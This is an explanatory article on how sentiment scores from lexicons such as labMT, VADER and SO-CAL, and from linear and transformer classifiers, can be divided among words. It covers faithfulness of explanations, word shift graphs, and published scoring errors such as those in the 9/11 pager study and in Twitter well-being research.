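# Explaining text scores word by word: transparent lexicons and black-box classifiers

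## Scores, classifiers and word-level explanations

A text score is a number that a program computes from a piece of writing to represent some property, such as how happy its wording is, how favourable a review is or how likely an email is to be spam. A text classifier is a program that puts a text into one of a fixed set of categories. Many classifiers first compute a score, such as the probability that a review is positive, and then apply a cut-off. Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* lists spam filtering, identifying a text's language and working out who wrote it among the common uses of classification. Its main example is sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a writer feels positively or negatively about something.

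People who rely on such a score often want to know which words produced it. A word-level explanation lists the words, with a number beside each for how far it pushed the score up or down. How reliable the list is depends on how the program computes the score. For some programs the list is the calculation written out, while for others it is an estimate, and several methods of estimating give different lists.

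### Three ways to score a review

Take an eight-word product review: "This kettle is not great. The lid broke."

The program first cuts the text into tokens, the units it will count or transform. In simple systems a token is a word. Newer systems mostly use subwords, fragments that combine to make longer words, because no list of words is ever complete. Jurafsky and Martin note in *Words and Tokens* (2025) that a trillion running words of English contain 13 million distinct forms, even ignoring those that occur fewer than 40 times. A rare word such as "descaler" may therefore enter a model in two or three pieces, and getting a number for the whole word requires recombining them.

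Many methods then discard the order of the words and keep only how often each occurs, which is called a bag of words. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a film review reduced to "it" six times, "I" five times, "love" once and so on. Losing the order can matter, because "The kettle is great, not the lid" and "The lid is great, not the kettle" have opposite meanings but the same bag.

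A lexicon, which some researchers call a dictionary, is a list of words, each with a fixed score that does not depend on the text. The program looks up each word of the text and adds or averages the scores it finds. Suppose a small lexicon gives "great" +3 and "broke" −2 and omits the review's other six words. The review scores +1, and those two words account for the whole score. The score is wrong, since the review is a complaint and the lexicon has no entry for "not". Real lexicons are far larger. In *Sentiment analysis methods for understanding large-scale texts*, Reagan, Danforth and colleagues (2017) tested labMT, among others, which scores 10,222 words from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). They warn against using lexicons on single sentences. Lexicons should be used on large bodies of text, where some of the misreadings may cancel out.

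A linear classifier also has one fixed number per word, called a weight, but an algorithm learns the weights from examples that people have already labelled. In logistic regression, a common kind, the program multiplies the count *x* of each word by its weight *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose *b* is 0.1, "great" has a weight of 2.0, "not" −0.8 and "broke" −1.9, and the other words have zero. Then *z* is −0.6. *z* is the log-odds of a positive review, which is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the review is positive. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The program converts *z* to a probability with 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), which gives 0.35 here, so it labels the review negative. The words' contributions add up exactly in log-odds, but not in probability. Removing "great" would lower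 the probability from 0.35 to 0.07 here, but would barely change it in a review full of praise. "Not" contributes −0.8 whether the next word is "great" or "bad".

Lexicon sums and the log-odds of a linear classifier are both additive scores, made up of a constant and a separate term for each word. A transformer, the neural network design behind large language models, combines information from different words before it computes a score. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding. The list for "great" is initially the same in every text, apart from a component that marks its position. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe the next step, attention, as essentially a weighted sum. The program recomputes each token's list by mixing in the lists of other tokens, in proportions that depend on how well the lists match. After this step, the list for "great"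 in the kettle review depends partly on "not". Further arithmetic follows, and the program repeats both steps in each successive layer. A small classifier trained on labelled reviews then turns the final lists into a probability.

Unlike a linear classifier, whose weights are fixed before the review arrives, this model computes its attention weights from the review itself, so nobody can look up the effect of "great" in a table. Some of the score may also depend on "not" and "great" occurring together. This part, called an interaction, belongs to neither word alone.

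Size also makes transformer classifiers hard to follow. According to *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), BERT, an early transformer that researchers still use for classification, has 12 layers, a list of 768 numbers for each token and about 100 million learned parameters. Jurafsky and Martin call even a model with 550 million parameters relatively small. Such a classifier is a black box even when nothing about it is secret, because a person can have all its parameters on a laptop and still be unable to follow the calculation from the review to the verdict.

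### What "why this score?" can mean

The maker of the kettle might ask why the review got its score and have any of three questions in mind.

One question is how the program calculated this number from these words. For the lexicon, the answer is +3 and −2, which anyone can check by adding. For the linear classifier, it is the constant and the three weighted counts. For the transformer, the full answer is many millions of multiplications, which are of no use to a reader.

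Another question is why "great" counts for +3 in the first place. In a lexicon, the weights depend on how its makers chose them. The makers of labMT collected 50 ratings for each word through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The makers of an older lexicon, ANEW, collected ratings from psychology students. *Benchmarking sentiment analysis methods for large-scale texts* (Reagan, Danforth and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft of the Reagan paper, lists the words on which the two lexicons disagree most. "Lust" scores 4.64 in labMT, a little below the neutral 5, and 7.12 in ANEW. A third lexicon, MPQA, marks "laughter" as negative because it has a single negative entry for everything that begins with "laugh". A program could report exactly how much "laughter" contributed to an MPQA score, but the weight would still be absurd.

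A trained classifier's weights come from the labelled examples and the learning algorithm, and they can be just as puzzling. In their chapter on logistic regression, Jurafsky and Martin work through a film review with weights invented for teaching. The features are mostly counts of kinds of words. Three positive words from a lexicon add 7.5 to the log-odds, two negative ones subtract 10, a "no" subtracts 1.2, and three pronouns such as "I" and "you" add 1.5. The last feature, the logarithm of the review's length, adds 2.9. With the constant, the total is 0.83, which gives a probability of 0.70, so the classifier labels the review positive. Without the length term, the total would be −2.1 and the probability 0.11, so the label depends on the review's length. The list of contributions shows this, but not why a longer review should count as more positive.

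The remaining question is whether the score measures what its users think it measures. The kettle review's score of +1 does not. The sum is right and +3 is a sensible weight for "great", but the score is positive and the customer's opinion is negative. Scores for larger collections of text can also fail, even when every word is taken in its proper sense. For example, a newspaper's vocabulary may be a poor guide to its readers' mood. Checking a score is hard because it requires an independent record of the truth. Reagan and colleagues had four collections of text, but found public records of the true sentiment only for the film reviews and a small number of labelled tweets. For the rest, they compared the lexicons with one another and examined the words that contributed to the scores.

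Fully answering the calculation question does not answer the other two. It can provide clues to both, as the length term does, but someone has to notice them.

### Explanations, faithful and plausible

Researchers who explain classifiers distinguish local from global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the one for the kettle review, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all texts. A linear classifier provides both with almost no extra work. Its table of weights is a global explanation, and the weights multiplied by one review's word counts are a local one. A transformer has no such table, and most of the effort has gone into local explanations. The most common kind is an attribution, which gives a number for each word or token of the input.

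An attribution that gives each token one number cannot record a match between two tokens. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a model that checks a claim against a piece of evidence. The tokens that matter most might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but the verdict also rests partly on "Rodney" occurring in both the claim and the evidence, which the scores don't show. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify but do not endorse the assumption behind highlighting words in this way, which is that the parts of the input contribute independently of each other. This assumption is true by construction for a lexicon and at best an approximation for a transformer.

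The same paper draws the distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a transformer labels the kettle review negative and an attribution credits mostly the word "broke". Any reader would find that plausible. But if the training data held so many complaints about kettles that the model relies on the word "kettle", and "broke" hardly affects the label, then an attribution that singled out "kettle" would be faithful but implausible.

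Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one, which reflects how the model works. In their example, a judge receives a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with none. They also invent a system whose explanations are useful but have nothing to do with how the model works. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions. So neither users' approval of an explanation nor their success at a task is evidence that it is faithful. People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they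 would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that when a model's makers call it "inherently interpretable", that claim has to be verified like any other. Verifying it is easy for a lexicon score, because one only has to check that the contributions add up to the score. But this checks only the calculation, and doesn't show that the weights are right or that the score measures what it is meant to. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read has to leave out part of a complicated model, so they prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given purpose rather than whether it is faithful at all.

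Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Which measure to use remains an open question, and the choice matters outside research. In the United States, a lender that turns down an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and some banks' models are now black boxes.

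### The claim about looking under the hood

The main argument for using lexicons instead of classifiers is that lexicon scores are easier to explain. Reagan and colleagues concede that a classifier with enough training data for a particular kind of text will be more accurate on it. But they write that lexicons let users "look under the hood" at the words behind a score, in contrast to "black box (highly non-linear) methods". They do this with a word shift graph, a ranked bar chart of each word's contribution to the difference between two texts' scores. They consider such a tool essential for anyone who wants to understand why a score changes, including scientists.

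Reagan and colleagues also discuss words that a program takes in the wrong sense, but their claim changed between the 2016 draft and the 2017 published paper. The draft's example is "new", which appears constantly in New York Times articles, presumably because of the city's name, and which a lexicon scores as if it meant novel. They wrote that a word shift graph exposes this kind of error, which anyone can then correct, but that it "would remain hidden to nonlinear learning methods without new training". In the published version the example is "miss" in the newspaper's Society section, and the error "could remain hidden to users of nonlinear learning methods". The revision changes the substance of the claim as well as its tone. Retraining is the only remedy in the draft, whereas the published sentence is about what users can see, and it would be false of any classifier whose users had a dependable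 way to find such errors.

Sun sorts the current methods for attributing an output to tokens into families. Some methods delete or mask a word and record how the output changes. Others compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's embedding. Others fit a simple model that imitates the classifier near one text, as LIME does, or average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words, as SHAP does. The last family reads off the attention weights. Several of these methods date from 2016 and 2017, the years of the draft and the published paper. Researchers have since adapted them to models that write whole passages, and have added explanations in ordinary sentences and in step-by-step reasoning.

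Someone who runs a transformer over a year of kettle reviews can therefore get a ranked list of words for each classification, and it looks much like a lexicon's list. The 2017 claim holds against these methods only if their lists fail to show errors of context that a lexicon's list shows.

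## How a lexicon score is computed and divided among its words

A lexicon score is computed from people's reactions to single words, which researchers collected before anyone chose the text to be scored. If the score is a plain sum or average, it can be divided exactly among the words, although "contribution" has two meanings when the score is an average. Several popular tools add rules for words such as "not" and "very", so their scores don't divide as neatly.

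### Rating the words

In *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network*, Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011) built the labMT lexicon to track the mood of Twitter from day to day. They merged the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the New York Times) into a list of 10,222 words. Because they chose words only by frequency, the lexicon includes slang, plurals, some foreign words and even "the" and "of". Mechanical Turk workers rated how each word made them feel, guided by faces ranging from sad to happy, and a word's score is the mean of its 50 ratings. "Laughter" scores 8.50, "food" 7.44, "truck" 5.48, "the" 4.98, "greed" 3.06 and "terrorist" 1.30.

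The raters saw each word alone, so its score blends whatever senses they had in mind. "Patient" scores 5.04 in labMT but 6.71 in WK, another lexicon rated on Mechanical Turk. Reagan and colleagues suspect that such gaps arise partly because WK's makers collected as few as 14 ratings for some words. Scores for most words differ less between lexicons. Dodds and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.944 between labMT and the older ANEW on the words they share, even though the raters were different.

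Many lexicons, including the commercial lexicon LIWC, mark words only as −1, 0 or +1. Hutto and Gilbert (2014), in *VADER*, point out that LIWC gives "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" the same score, because each sentence has one positive word. The zeros can also mislead. Reagan and colleagues found that LIWC treats "lack" and "billion" as neutral, while their labMT scores are 3.16 and 7.56.

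Lexicons have grown since then. *Machine individuality* (2026) uses a version of the NRC VAD lexicon with 19,971 English terms, and *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026) uses a later version with 44,728. The latter paper also uses a French lexicon of 2,001,517 words, whose scores do not come strictly from native speakers.

### Finding the words in a text

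The program next matches the words of the text to lexicon entries. With labMT, only exact forms match. Dodds and colleagues chose not to strip endings because a verb's forms can have quite different scores. For example, "have" scores 5.82 and "had" 4.74, and "capture" scores 4.18 and "captured" 3.22.

Other lexicons save effort by using stems, such as MPQA's single entry for every word that begins with "laugh". Of MPQA's 7,192 entries, 1,605 are stems. Another stem is "mar*", which MPQA also scores as negative. Reagan and colleagues found that it matches 1,211 different words in the New York Times, and the most frequent is "married", a happy word in labMT at 6.76. When a word matches both a full entry and a stem, they use the full entry's score.

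A word's score can also depend on its part of speech. MPQA scores "deep" and "precious" as both +1 and −1, and Reagan and colleagues dropped such words because their program did not identify parts of speech. *Lexicon-Based Methods for Sentiment Analysis* (Taboada, Brooke and colleagues, 2011) describes SO-CAL, a tool that does identify them. It has separate lists for adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs, so "novel" is positive as an adjective and neutral as a noun. Separate lists do not help with "inspire", which is a verb both in "The teacher inspired her students", where it is praise, and in "This movie was inspired by true events", where it is neutral. Its SO-CAL score of +2 is a compromise between the two uses.

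Words without an entry drop out. labMT's score for a text is the average over the words that remain:

*m* = (*h*₁*c*₁ + *h*₂*c*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*c*ₖ) / *N*

Here *h* is a word's score, *c* is the number of times it occurs, and *N* is the total of those counts. Suppose the only matches in a short text are "laughter" (8.50), "book" (7.24) and "hospital" (3.50). Their mean is 6.41. If the text also contains "the" seven times, the mean falls to 5.41, though the text's mood hasn't changed.

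This is why users of labMT usually remove the near-neutral words. Dodds and colleagues removed every word whose score lies within 1 of the neutral 5, which left 3,686 words. Removing words lowers coverage, the share of a text's words that the lexicon scores. The remaining words make up about 23% of the words on Twitter, so more than three quarters of what people wrote has no effect on the score. That is still higher coverage than ANEW's 1,034 words, which its makers chose for their emotional meaning and which cover only 3.7%.

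A wider neutral band makes the daily scores swing more but leaves fewer words to measure with. Dodds and colleagues tried many widths and found that the pattern of rises and falls over time hardly changed as long as the cut-off lay between 0.5 and 2.5 points from neutral. The overall level of the scores rose with the width of the band, because English speakers use positive words more often than negative ones. A rise or fall in a labMT score is therefore easier to interpret than the score itself, which depends partly on the width the analyst chose.

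Higher coverage does not guarantee a better score either. Taboada and colleagues went through 50 film reviews and added the 228 sentiment words that SO-CAL lacked, and its performance on that collection of reviews dropped by 4%. They think the rarer words mostly described the films' contents and gave little indication of whether the reviewer liked them.

### Two exact meanings of "contribution"

When a text's lexicon score is the sum of its word scores, a word with score *h* that occurs *c* times contributes *hc*. Deleting every occurrence of the word lowers the text's score by exactly that contribution. Without "great", for instance, the kettle review's lexicon score would fall by 3, from +1 to −2.

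In an average they differ. Take a text with *N* matched words and mean *m*, so that the scores total *Nm*. One occurrence of a word with score *h* supplies *h*/*N* of the mean, and the *N* shares add up to *m*. Now delete that occurrence. The total falls to *Nm* − *h*, but the number of matched words also falls, to *N* − 1, and the new mean is (*Nm* − *h*)/(*N* − 1). The deletion has therefore lowered the mean by

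*m* − (*Nm* − *h*)/(*N* − 1) = [(*N* − 1)*m* − *Nm* + *h*]/(*N* − 1) = (*h* − *m*)/(*N* − 1)

This is the word's leave-one-out effect. It is positive for words above the mean and negative for words below it. For the three-word example, the two calculations give:

| Word | Score | Share of the mean | Mean without the word | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laughter | 8.50 | 2.83 | 5.37 | 1.04 |
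| book | 7.24 | 2.41 | 6.00 | 0.41 |
| hospital | 3.50 | 1.17 | 7.87 | −1.46 |

So "hospital" contributed 1.17 points to the score, but the score is also 1.46 points lower than it would be without the word. Both figures are exact. The shares add up to the current score, while the leave-one-out effects show how the score would change if an editor removed a word.

A drawback of the shares is that they depend on where the scale starts. On a scale from 1 to 9, every word has a positive share, even "terrorist". If the analyst counts from the neutral 5, the three shares become 1.17, 0.75 and −0.50, and add up to 1.41, the text's distance from neutral. The leave-one-out effects stay the same, because moving the zero changes *h* and *m* equally, but they depend on the rest of the text. In a text with only "laughter" and "book", deleting "book" would raise the mean from 7.87 to 8.50, so a word that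 people rate as happy would count as lowering the score.

Leave-one-out effects also cannot serve as parts of the score, because they sum to zero for any average. Adding the effects of two words does not predict what happens when both are deleted. Deleting "laughter" and "hospital" together leaves "book" alone at 7.24, a rise of 0.83, whereas their separate effects add up to a rise of 0.41. A ranked list of words is therefore ambiguous, even for the simplest lexicon, unless its maker states which quantity it shows. Word shift graphs, which compare two texts, measure each word's score relative to the mean of one of them.

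### VADER's rules

VADER is a free tool for scoring short texts such as tweets. Hutto and Gilbert built its lexicon in much the same way as labMT. They gathered over 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms and had ten people rate each from −4 to +4. They kept about 7,500, dropping those with a mean of zero or widely scattered ratings. "Okay" has a mean rating of 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The lexicon file also includes the individual ratings, so anyone can see that the 3.2 for "love" comes from eight 3s and two 4s, as a notebook on nbviewer shows.

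Unlike labMT, VADER also takes account of how words stand together. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, publish the program as part of NLTK, a Python library for language processing. Its main rules are these:

- A sentiment word in capitals moves 0.733 further from zero, unless the whole text is in capitals.
- An intensifier such as "very" moves the next sentiment word 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" moves it the same amount closer. The effect weakens a little if other words stand in between.
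- A negation such as "not" among the three preceding words multiplies the sentiment word's score by −0.74.
- "But" halves the scores before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5.
- Each exclamation mark, up to four, adds 0.292 to a positive total or subtracts it from a negative one.

The program adds up the adjusted scores and converts the total *s* to *s*/√(*s*² + 15), which always lies between −1 and 1. VADER's documentation calls the result the compound score.

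Some of the constants come from an experiment. Hutto and Gilbert wrote variants of 30 tweets, for instance with and without capitals, and asked 30 people to rate them. Capitals made the ratings 0.733 more extreme on average, and the program uses that number unchanged. The paper reports no such experiment for the −0.74 or for the weights around "but".

Take the sentence "The lid is not very good, but the kettle is GREAT!" The calculation goes as follows:

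1. "Good" starts at 1.9. "Very" raises it to 2.193, and "not" turns that into −1.623.
2. "GREAT" starts at 3.1, and its capitals raise it to 3.833.
3. "But" halves the −1.623 to −0.811 and increases the 3.833 to 5.750.
4. The total is 4.938, and the exclamation mark brings it to 5.230.
5. Dividing 5.230 by √(5.230² + 15) gives a compound score of 0.804.

The same arithmetic reproduces the outputs in vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example*. "The book was good." has one sentiment word, "good", which scores 1.9, and 1.9/√(1.9² + 15) is 0.4404, as published.

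Every number in the calculation has a known origin, yet none of them is the contribution of "not". The word has no score of its own and acts only through "good". A version of VADER for the language R, which R-universe documents, does return a score for each word. For this sentence, however, such a list would have zeros for "not", "very" and "but". Deleting words one at a time gives a different picture:

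| Version of the sentence | Compound score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.804 |
| Without "very" | 0.809 |
| Without "not" | 0.879 |
| Without "good" | 0.842 |
| Without "not" and "good" | 0.842 |
| Without "but" | 0.543 |
| Without "GREAT" | −0.274 |

Deleting "good" raises the score from 0.804 to 0.842 if "not" is present, but lowers it from 0.879 to 0.842 if "not" has already been deleted. No single number for "good" fits both cases, and there is a proof that no additive score can handle negation in general. The effect of the exclamation mark also depends on the other words. It makes the complete sentence's score more positive, but without "GREAT" the total is negative and the mark makes it more negative.

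The final conversion adds a further complication because it compresses large totals. "Great" scores 0.62 and "great great" scores 0.85, so the second "great" adds only 0.23. One can easily avoid this problem by explaining the total *s* instead of the compound score, just as one explains a linear classifier in log-odds rather than probability. The total *s* is an ordinary additive score when none of the other rules apply to the text, but when they do, the same problem arises with "not" and "good" as for the compound score.

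Hutto and Gilbert present openness as one of VADER's main advantages. Its lexicon and rules are "directly accessible", and anyone can inspect and change them. Users can therefore trace a wrong score to its cause. In GitHub's *Incorrect results for sentences containing negations* (2019), a user complains that "Not the worst ever but definitely worst this year" scores 0.879, which is strongly positive. To find the words before a sentiment word, VADER's code looks up that word's position, but the lookup always returns the word's first occurrence. For the second "worst", the program therefore checks the words before the first one, finds "not" and reverses the second "worst" as well.

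The published scores imply lexicon values of −3.1 for "worst" and +1.7 for "definitely", and with those values the faulty calculation gives exactly 0.879. With the correct position, the sentence would score about −0.24. A reader can work all this out by hand, yet the NLTK code still had the faulty instruction in 2025, six years after the complaint.

Users also need a threshold to turn the score into a label, and VADER's own sources give different ones. Hutto and Gilbert count a text as positive above 0.05, while vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* sets the threshold at 0.5. "The book was good." is therefore positive by Hutto and Gilbert's threshold and neutral by the documentation's, although each word contributes the same amount in both cases.

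Some users keep the lexicon and leave out the rules. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (2026) describes the scores in GDELT, a large database of world news. They include one from labMT and one under the name VADER, which is a plain average of word scores with no adjustment for negation or emphasis. This average would give the kettle sentence 2.5, the mean of 1.9 and 3.1, and treat the complaint about the lid as praise. Unlike VADER's own score, it divides exactly among its words, so a reader cannot tell from the tool's name alone which kind of explanation is possible. The rules do add some accuracy. Hutto and Gilbert applied them to all the lexicons and trained classifiers in their comparison and report an average gain of 2.1% in F1, a common measure of how well a program sorts texts into categories.

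### SO-CAL's treatment of "not"

VADER's rule for negation makes "not very good" more negative than "not good", although many English speakers would call it the milder criticism. "Very" strengthens "good" before "not" reverses it, so "not very good" comes to −1.623 before the final conversion, compared with −1.406 for "not good".

Taboada and colleagues built SO-CAL to avoid this. Its lexicon has about 5,000 words with scores from −5 to +5, and "not" shifts a word's score by 4 points towards the opposite side instead of changing its sign. "Good" scores +3, so "not good" scores −1. "Very" adds 25%, so "very good" scores 3.75 and "not very good" scores −0.25. "Excellent" scores +5, so "not excellent" scores +1, whereas changing the sign would give it −5, the same score as "atrocious".

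Even with a fixed shift, "not" has no contribution of its own, because the shift is −4 before a positive word, +4 before a negative one, and absent without a sentiment word nearby. Other rules in SO-CAL also make a word's contribution depend on the rest of the text. The second occurrence of a word counts for half its score, the third for a third and so on, so four uses of "excellent" add about 10.4 points instead of 20. In "This should have been a great movie", the program doesn't count "great" because of "should".

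Taboada and colleagues also ran SO-CAL with a change of sign in place of the shift. The shift correctly classified 78.74% of reviews of films, cameras, hotels and other products, and the change of sign 78.37%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. The two versions attribute a different contribution to "not" in almost every sentence that contains it, and their accuracy gives hardly any reason to believe one over the other.

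## Word shift graphs: the errors they expose and what they leave hidden

If a newspaper's average labMT score falls from one month to the next, a word shift graph can show which words brought it down. It divides the difference between the two averages exactly among the words. These graphs have helped researchers find serious errors in lexicon scores, but some errors never appear in them, and others look like genuine findings.

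### Dividing the difference between two averages

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be a word's shares of the matched words in two texts, and *h* its lexicon score. A text's average is the sum of every word's score times its share, so the difference between the averages is

*m*₂ − *m*₁ = Σ *h*(*p*₂ − *p*₁)

where Σ means adding up over all the words. Each term could serve as a word's contribution, but because every labMT score is positive, any word that became rarer would seem to lower the average. Analysts therefore subtract a reference score *r* from each word's score first:

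contribution = (*p*₂ − *p*₁)(*h* − *r*)

Subtracting the reference *r* does not change the sum of the contributions, which is still the difference between the averages. The shares in each text add up to 1, so the changes in share add up to 0, and they still add up to 0 when each is multiplied by *r*.

A word raises the second text's average score if it scores above the reference and is more common than in the first text, or if it scores below the reference and is rarer. The other two combinations lower the average. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) draws a bar for each word, with the longest at the top. Bars point right for a rise and left for a fall, and their colours and shades distinguish the four combinations.

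Suppose a village newsletter has ten matched words in March: "book" five times, "laughter" and "hospital" twice each, and "engaged" once. April's issue has twenty: "book", "laughter" and "engaged" six times each, and "hospital" twice. The average labMT score rises by 0.284, from 6.636 to 6.920. The table divides this rise using three different references.

| Word | Score | March share | April share | *r* = 0 | *r* = 6.636 (March's mean) | *r* = 5 (neutral) |
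|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| laughter | 8.50 | 20% | 30% | +0.850 | +0.186 | +0.350 |
| book | 7.24 | 50% | 30% | −1.448 | −0.121 | −0.448 |
| engaged | 6.16 | 10% | 30% | +1.232 | −0.095 | +0.232 |
| hospital | 3.50 | 20% | 10% | −0.350 | +0.314 | +0.150 |
| Total | | | | +0.284 | +0.284 | +0.284 |

All three columns are exact, but they explain the rise differently. With March's mean as the reference, the main reason for the rise is that "hospital" became rarer. With the neutral score of 5 as the reference, "hospital" has the shortest bar and "book" the longest, and "engaged" switches from lowering the average to raising it.

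Reagan and colleagues use the mean of one of the texts as the reference score, while Gallagher and colleagues use the neutral point, 5, in their labMT graphs. The mean is suited to explaining what moved the average, because adding words that score 6.16 to a text that averages 6.636 lowers its average. To see whether the text gained words that people rate as happy, the neutral point is suitable. Reagan and colleagues also express each contribution as a percentage of the difference between the two averages. When that difference is small, a single word can exceed 100%, and "hospital" would reach 110% here.

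Gallagher and colleagues extended the method to cases where the word scores themselves differ between the texts, as they may when the texts come from different periods. With scores *h*₁ and *h*₂, a word's contribution is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁)[(*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 − *r*] + [(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2](*h*₂ − *h*₁)

The part before the plus sign reflects the change in how often people use the word, and the part after it the change in the word's score. Suppose a word's share rises from 1% to 2% while its score falls from 0.5 to 0.3, on a scale where neutral is 0. The more frequent use adds 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004, and the lower score subtracts 0.015 × 0.2 = 0.003. The word's contribution is therefore 0.001, which equals 0.02 × 0.3 − 0.01 × 0.5.

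Gallagher and colleagues compared speeches by US presidents Lyndon B. Johnson and George W. Bush. With labMT, Bush's speeches score lower partly because he used "terror", "weapons" and "tax" more often. They then used SocialSent, a set of lexicons that a machine-learning program adapted to each decade. The largest component of the difference was then a fall in the scores of words such as "nation" between the 1960s and the 2000s, although rises in other words' scores offset much of it. The graph still divides the difference exactly, but much of that division depends on how the program rescored the words, which the graph does not explain.

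### Errors that came to light

Reagan and colleagues used six lexicons to compare each of the 24 sections of the New York Times with the whole newspaper. The Society section ranked happiest with four of them (labMT, ANEW, WK and LIWC). The top words in its labMT graph are "graduated", "father" and "university", which fits the section's coverage of weddings and degrees. The section ranked 11th with the Opinion Lexicon (OL) and 18th with MPQA.

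The MPQA graph shows the reason. The negative stem "mar*" is at the top, with 36,750 matches for "married" alone, and "retire*" is next. Reagan and colleagues blocked five entries that the newspaper uses in other senses ("mar*", "retire*", "vice", "bar*" and "miss*"), but removing these worst errors was not enough to repair the score, and the section rose only to 15th. With OL, deleting just "vice" and "miss" raised the section from 11th to either first or second; the 2016 draft gives each rank once.

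Errors that support the expected result are easier to overlook. LIWC ranked the section first, with its entry "rich*" contributing most. Reagan and colleagues said they would drop "miss" and "trust" from LIWC for this newspaper, but they did not question "rich*". Yet elsewhere in the draft they list "Richard" and "Richardson" among the words LIWC counts as positive, and a page of wedding announcements must contain many men named Richard. They also had no independent record of the sections' mood, so "repairing" a lexicon meant making it agree better with the others.

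Gallagher and colleagues found similar misreadings in *Moby Dick*. With labMT, the second half of the novel scores 0.09 lower than the first, and "cried", "cry" and "coffin" contribute heavily to the fall. They found that in the text "cried" often just means "said", and about a third of the uses of "coffin" are the surname Coffin. Without the three words, the difference shrinks to 0.07. Keeping "coffin" and removing only the surname gives a difference of 0.08.

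They also compared tweets from inside and outside urban parks in 25 American cities. The tweets from parks scored 0.12 higher, but only 0.10 higher without the words "park", "beach", "zoo", "museum", "music" and "festival". Here the lexicon had the right sense of each word, but people at a beach write "beach" to say where they are, which may not mean they are happy. Gallagher and colleagues think either keeping or removing such words is defensible, and they ask researchers to make the choice openly.

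A far larger error affected research on the attacks of 11 September 2001. Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff analysed pager messages from that day, which WikiLeaks had published. The data contained 573,000 records from more than 85,000 pagers, according to the University of Mainz's *Sadness, fear, anger*. They counted LIWC's words for sadness, anxiety and anger in half-hour blocks, and concluded in 2010 that people "steadily became angrier", as quoted in *Emotions in pagers after 9/11*.

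Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched the messages for each anger word and found 16,624 instances. Of these, 5,974 came from almost identical messages to a single pager. Each was an automatic request to reboot a machine and contained the word "CRITICAL", which LIWC lists under anger. The first arrived at 11:42 a.m., and by 3:30 p.m. they were arriving at a rate of 552 an hour. Meanwhile, the total number of messages was falling, so these made up a growing share. Removing them lowered the correlation between the time of day and the number of anger words per message from 0.84 to 0.20, where 1 is a perfect straight-line rise and 0 is no linear trend.

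Pury found that, without the automatic messages, people still used about twice as many anger words per message after the first attack as before it (0.039 against 0.019), but there was no significant upward trend from then on. *2.3.9 Dirty*, in the textbook Bit by Bit, makes a stronger claim, that removing the messages "completely eliminates" the apparent increase in anger. The original researchers replied in *Automatic or the people?* (2011), and Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* reports that they conceded their study had serious flaws.

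A word shift graph of the afternoon against the morning would very probably have had "critical" near the top. LIWC's anger score is an average in which anger words count as 1 and all others as 0, so each anger word contributes exactly the change in its share of the text. But the bar would have been just as long if thousands of people had written that they were critical of the government, because a bag of words doesn't record who wrote what or how often the same message recurs. Pury found the cause by reading messages. She recommends that researchers read samples of each key word in context and look for repeated false matches.

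A similar graph might not have revealed the problem in a later study. In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (2020), Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues scored over a billion tweets, grouped by US county, and compared the scores with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey. Across 1,208 counties, people tended to report lower life satisfaction where the tweets scored higher. The correlation was −0.27 for labMT and −0.21 for LIWC's list of positive words.

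Much of the error came from a few very common words. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the positive LIWC words in the tweets and were more frequent in poorer and less happy counties. When Jaidka and colleagues dropped these three words from LIWC, its correlation with reported happiness changed from −0.13 to 0.13. Dropping 15 words from labMT changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. They used the same survey to identify the misleading words and to measure the improvement, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

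On a word shift graph comparing two such counties, "love" would have raised the unhappier county's score, and few readers would have suspected a mistake. Only the survey exposed the problem, which Jaidka and colleagues attribute to differences in how people write in different regions and income groups. "Mortgages" causes the opposite error, because it sounds negative but homeowners tend to be the ones who use it. The tweets did contain information about well-being, since a model trained directly on the survey answers reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64.

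### Errors without a bar

Because of how the formula works, a word shift graph cannot show some errors, most obviously those caused by words missing from the lexicon. If the newsletter's April issue had also mentioned "burglary" ten times and labMT had no entry for it, the table would be the same.

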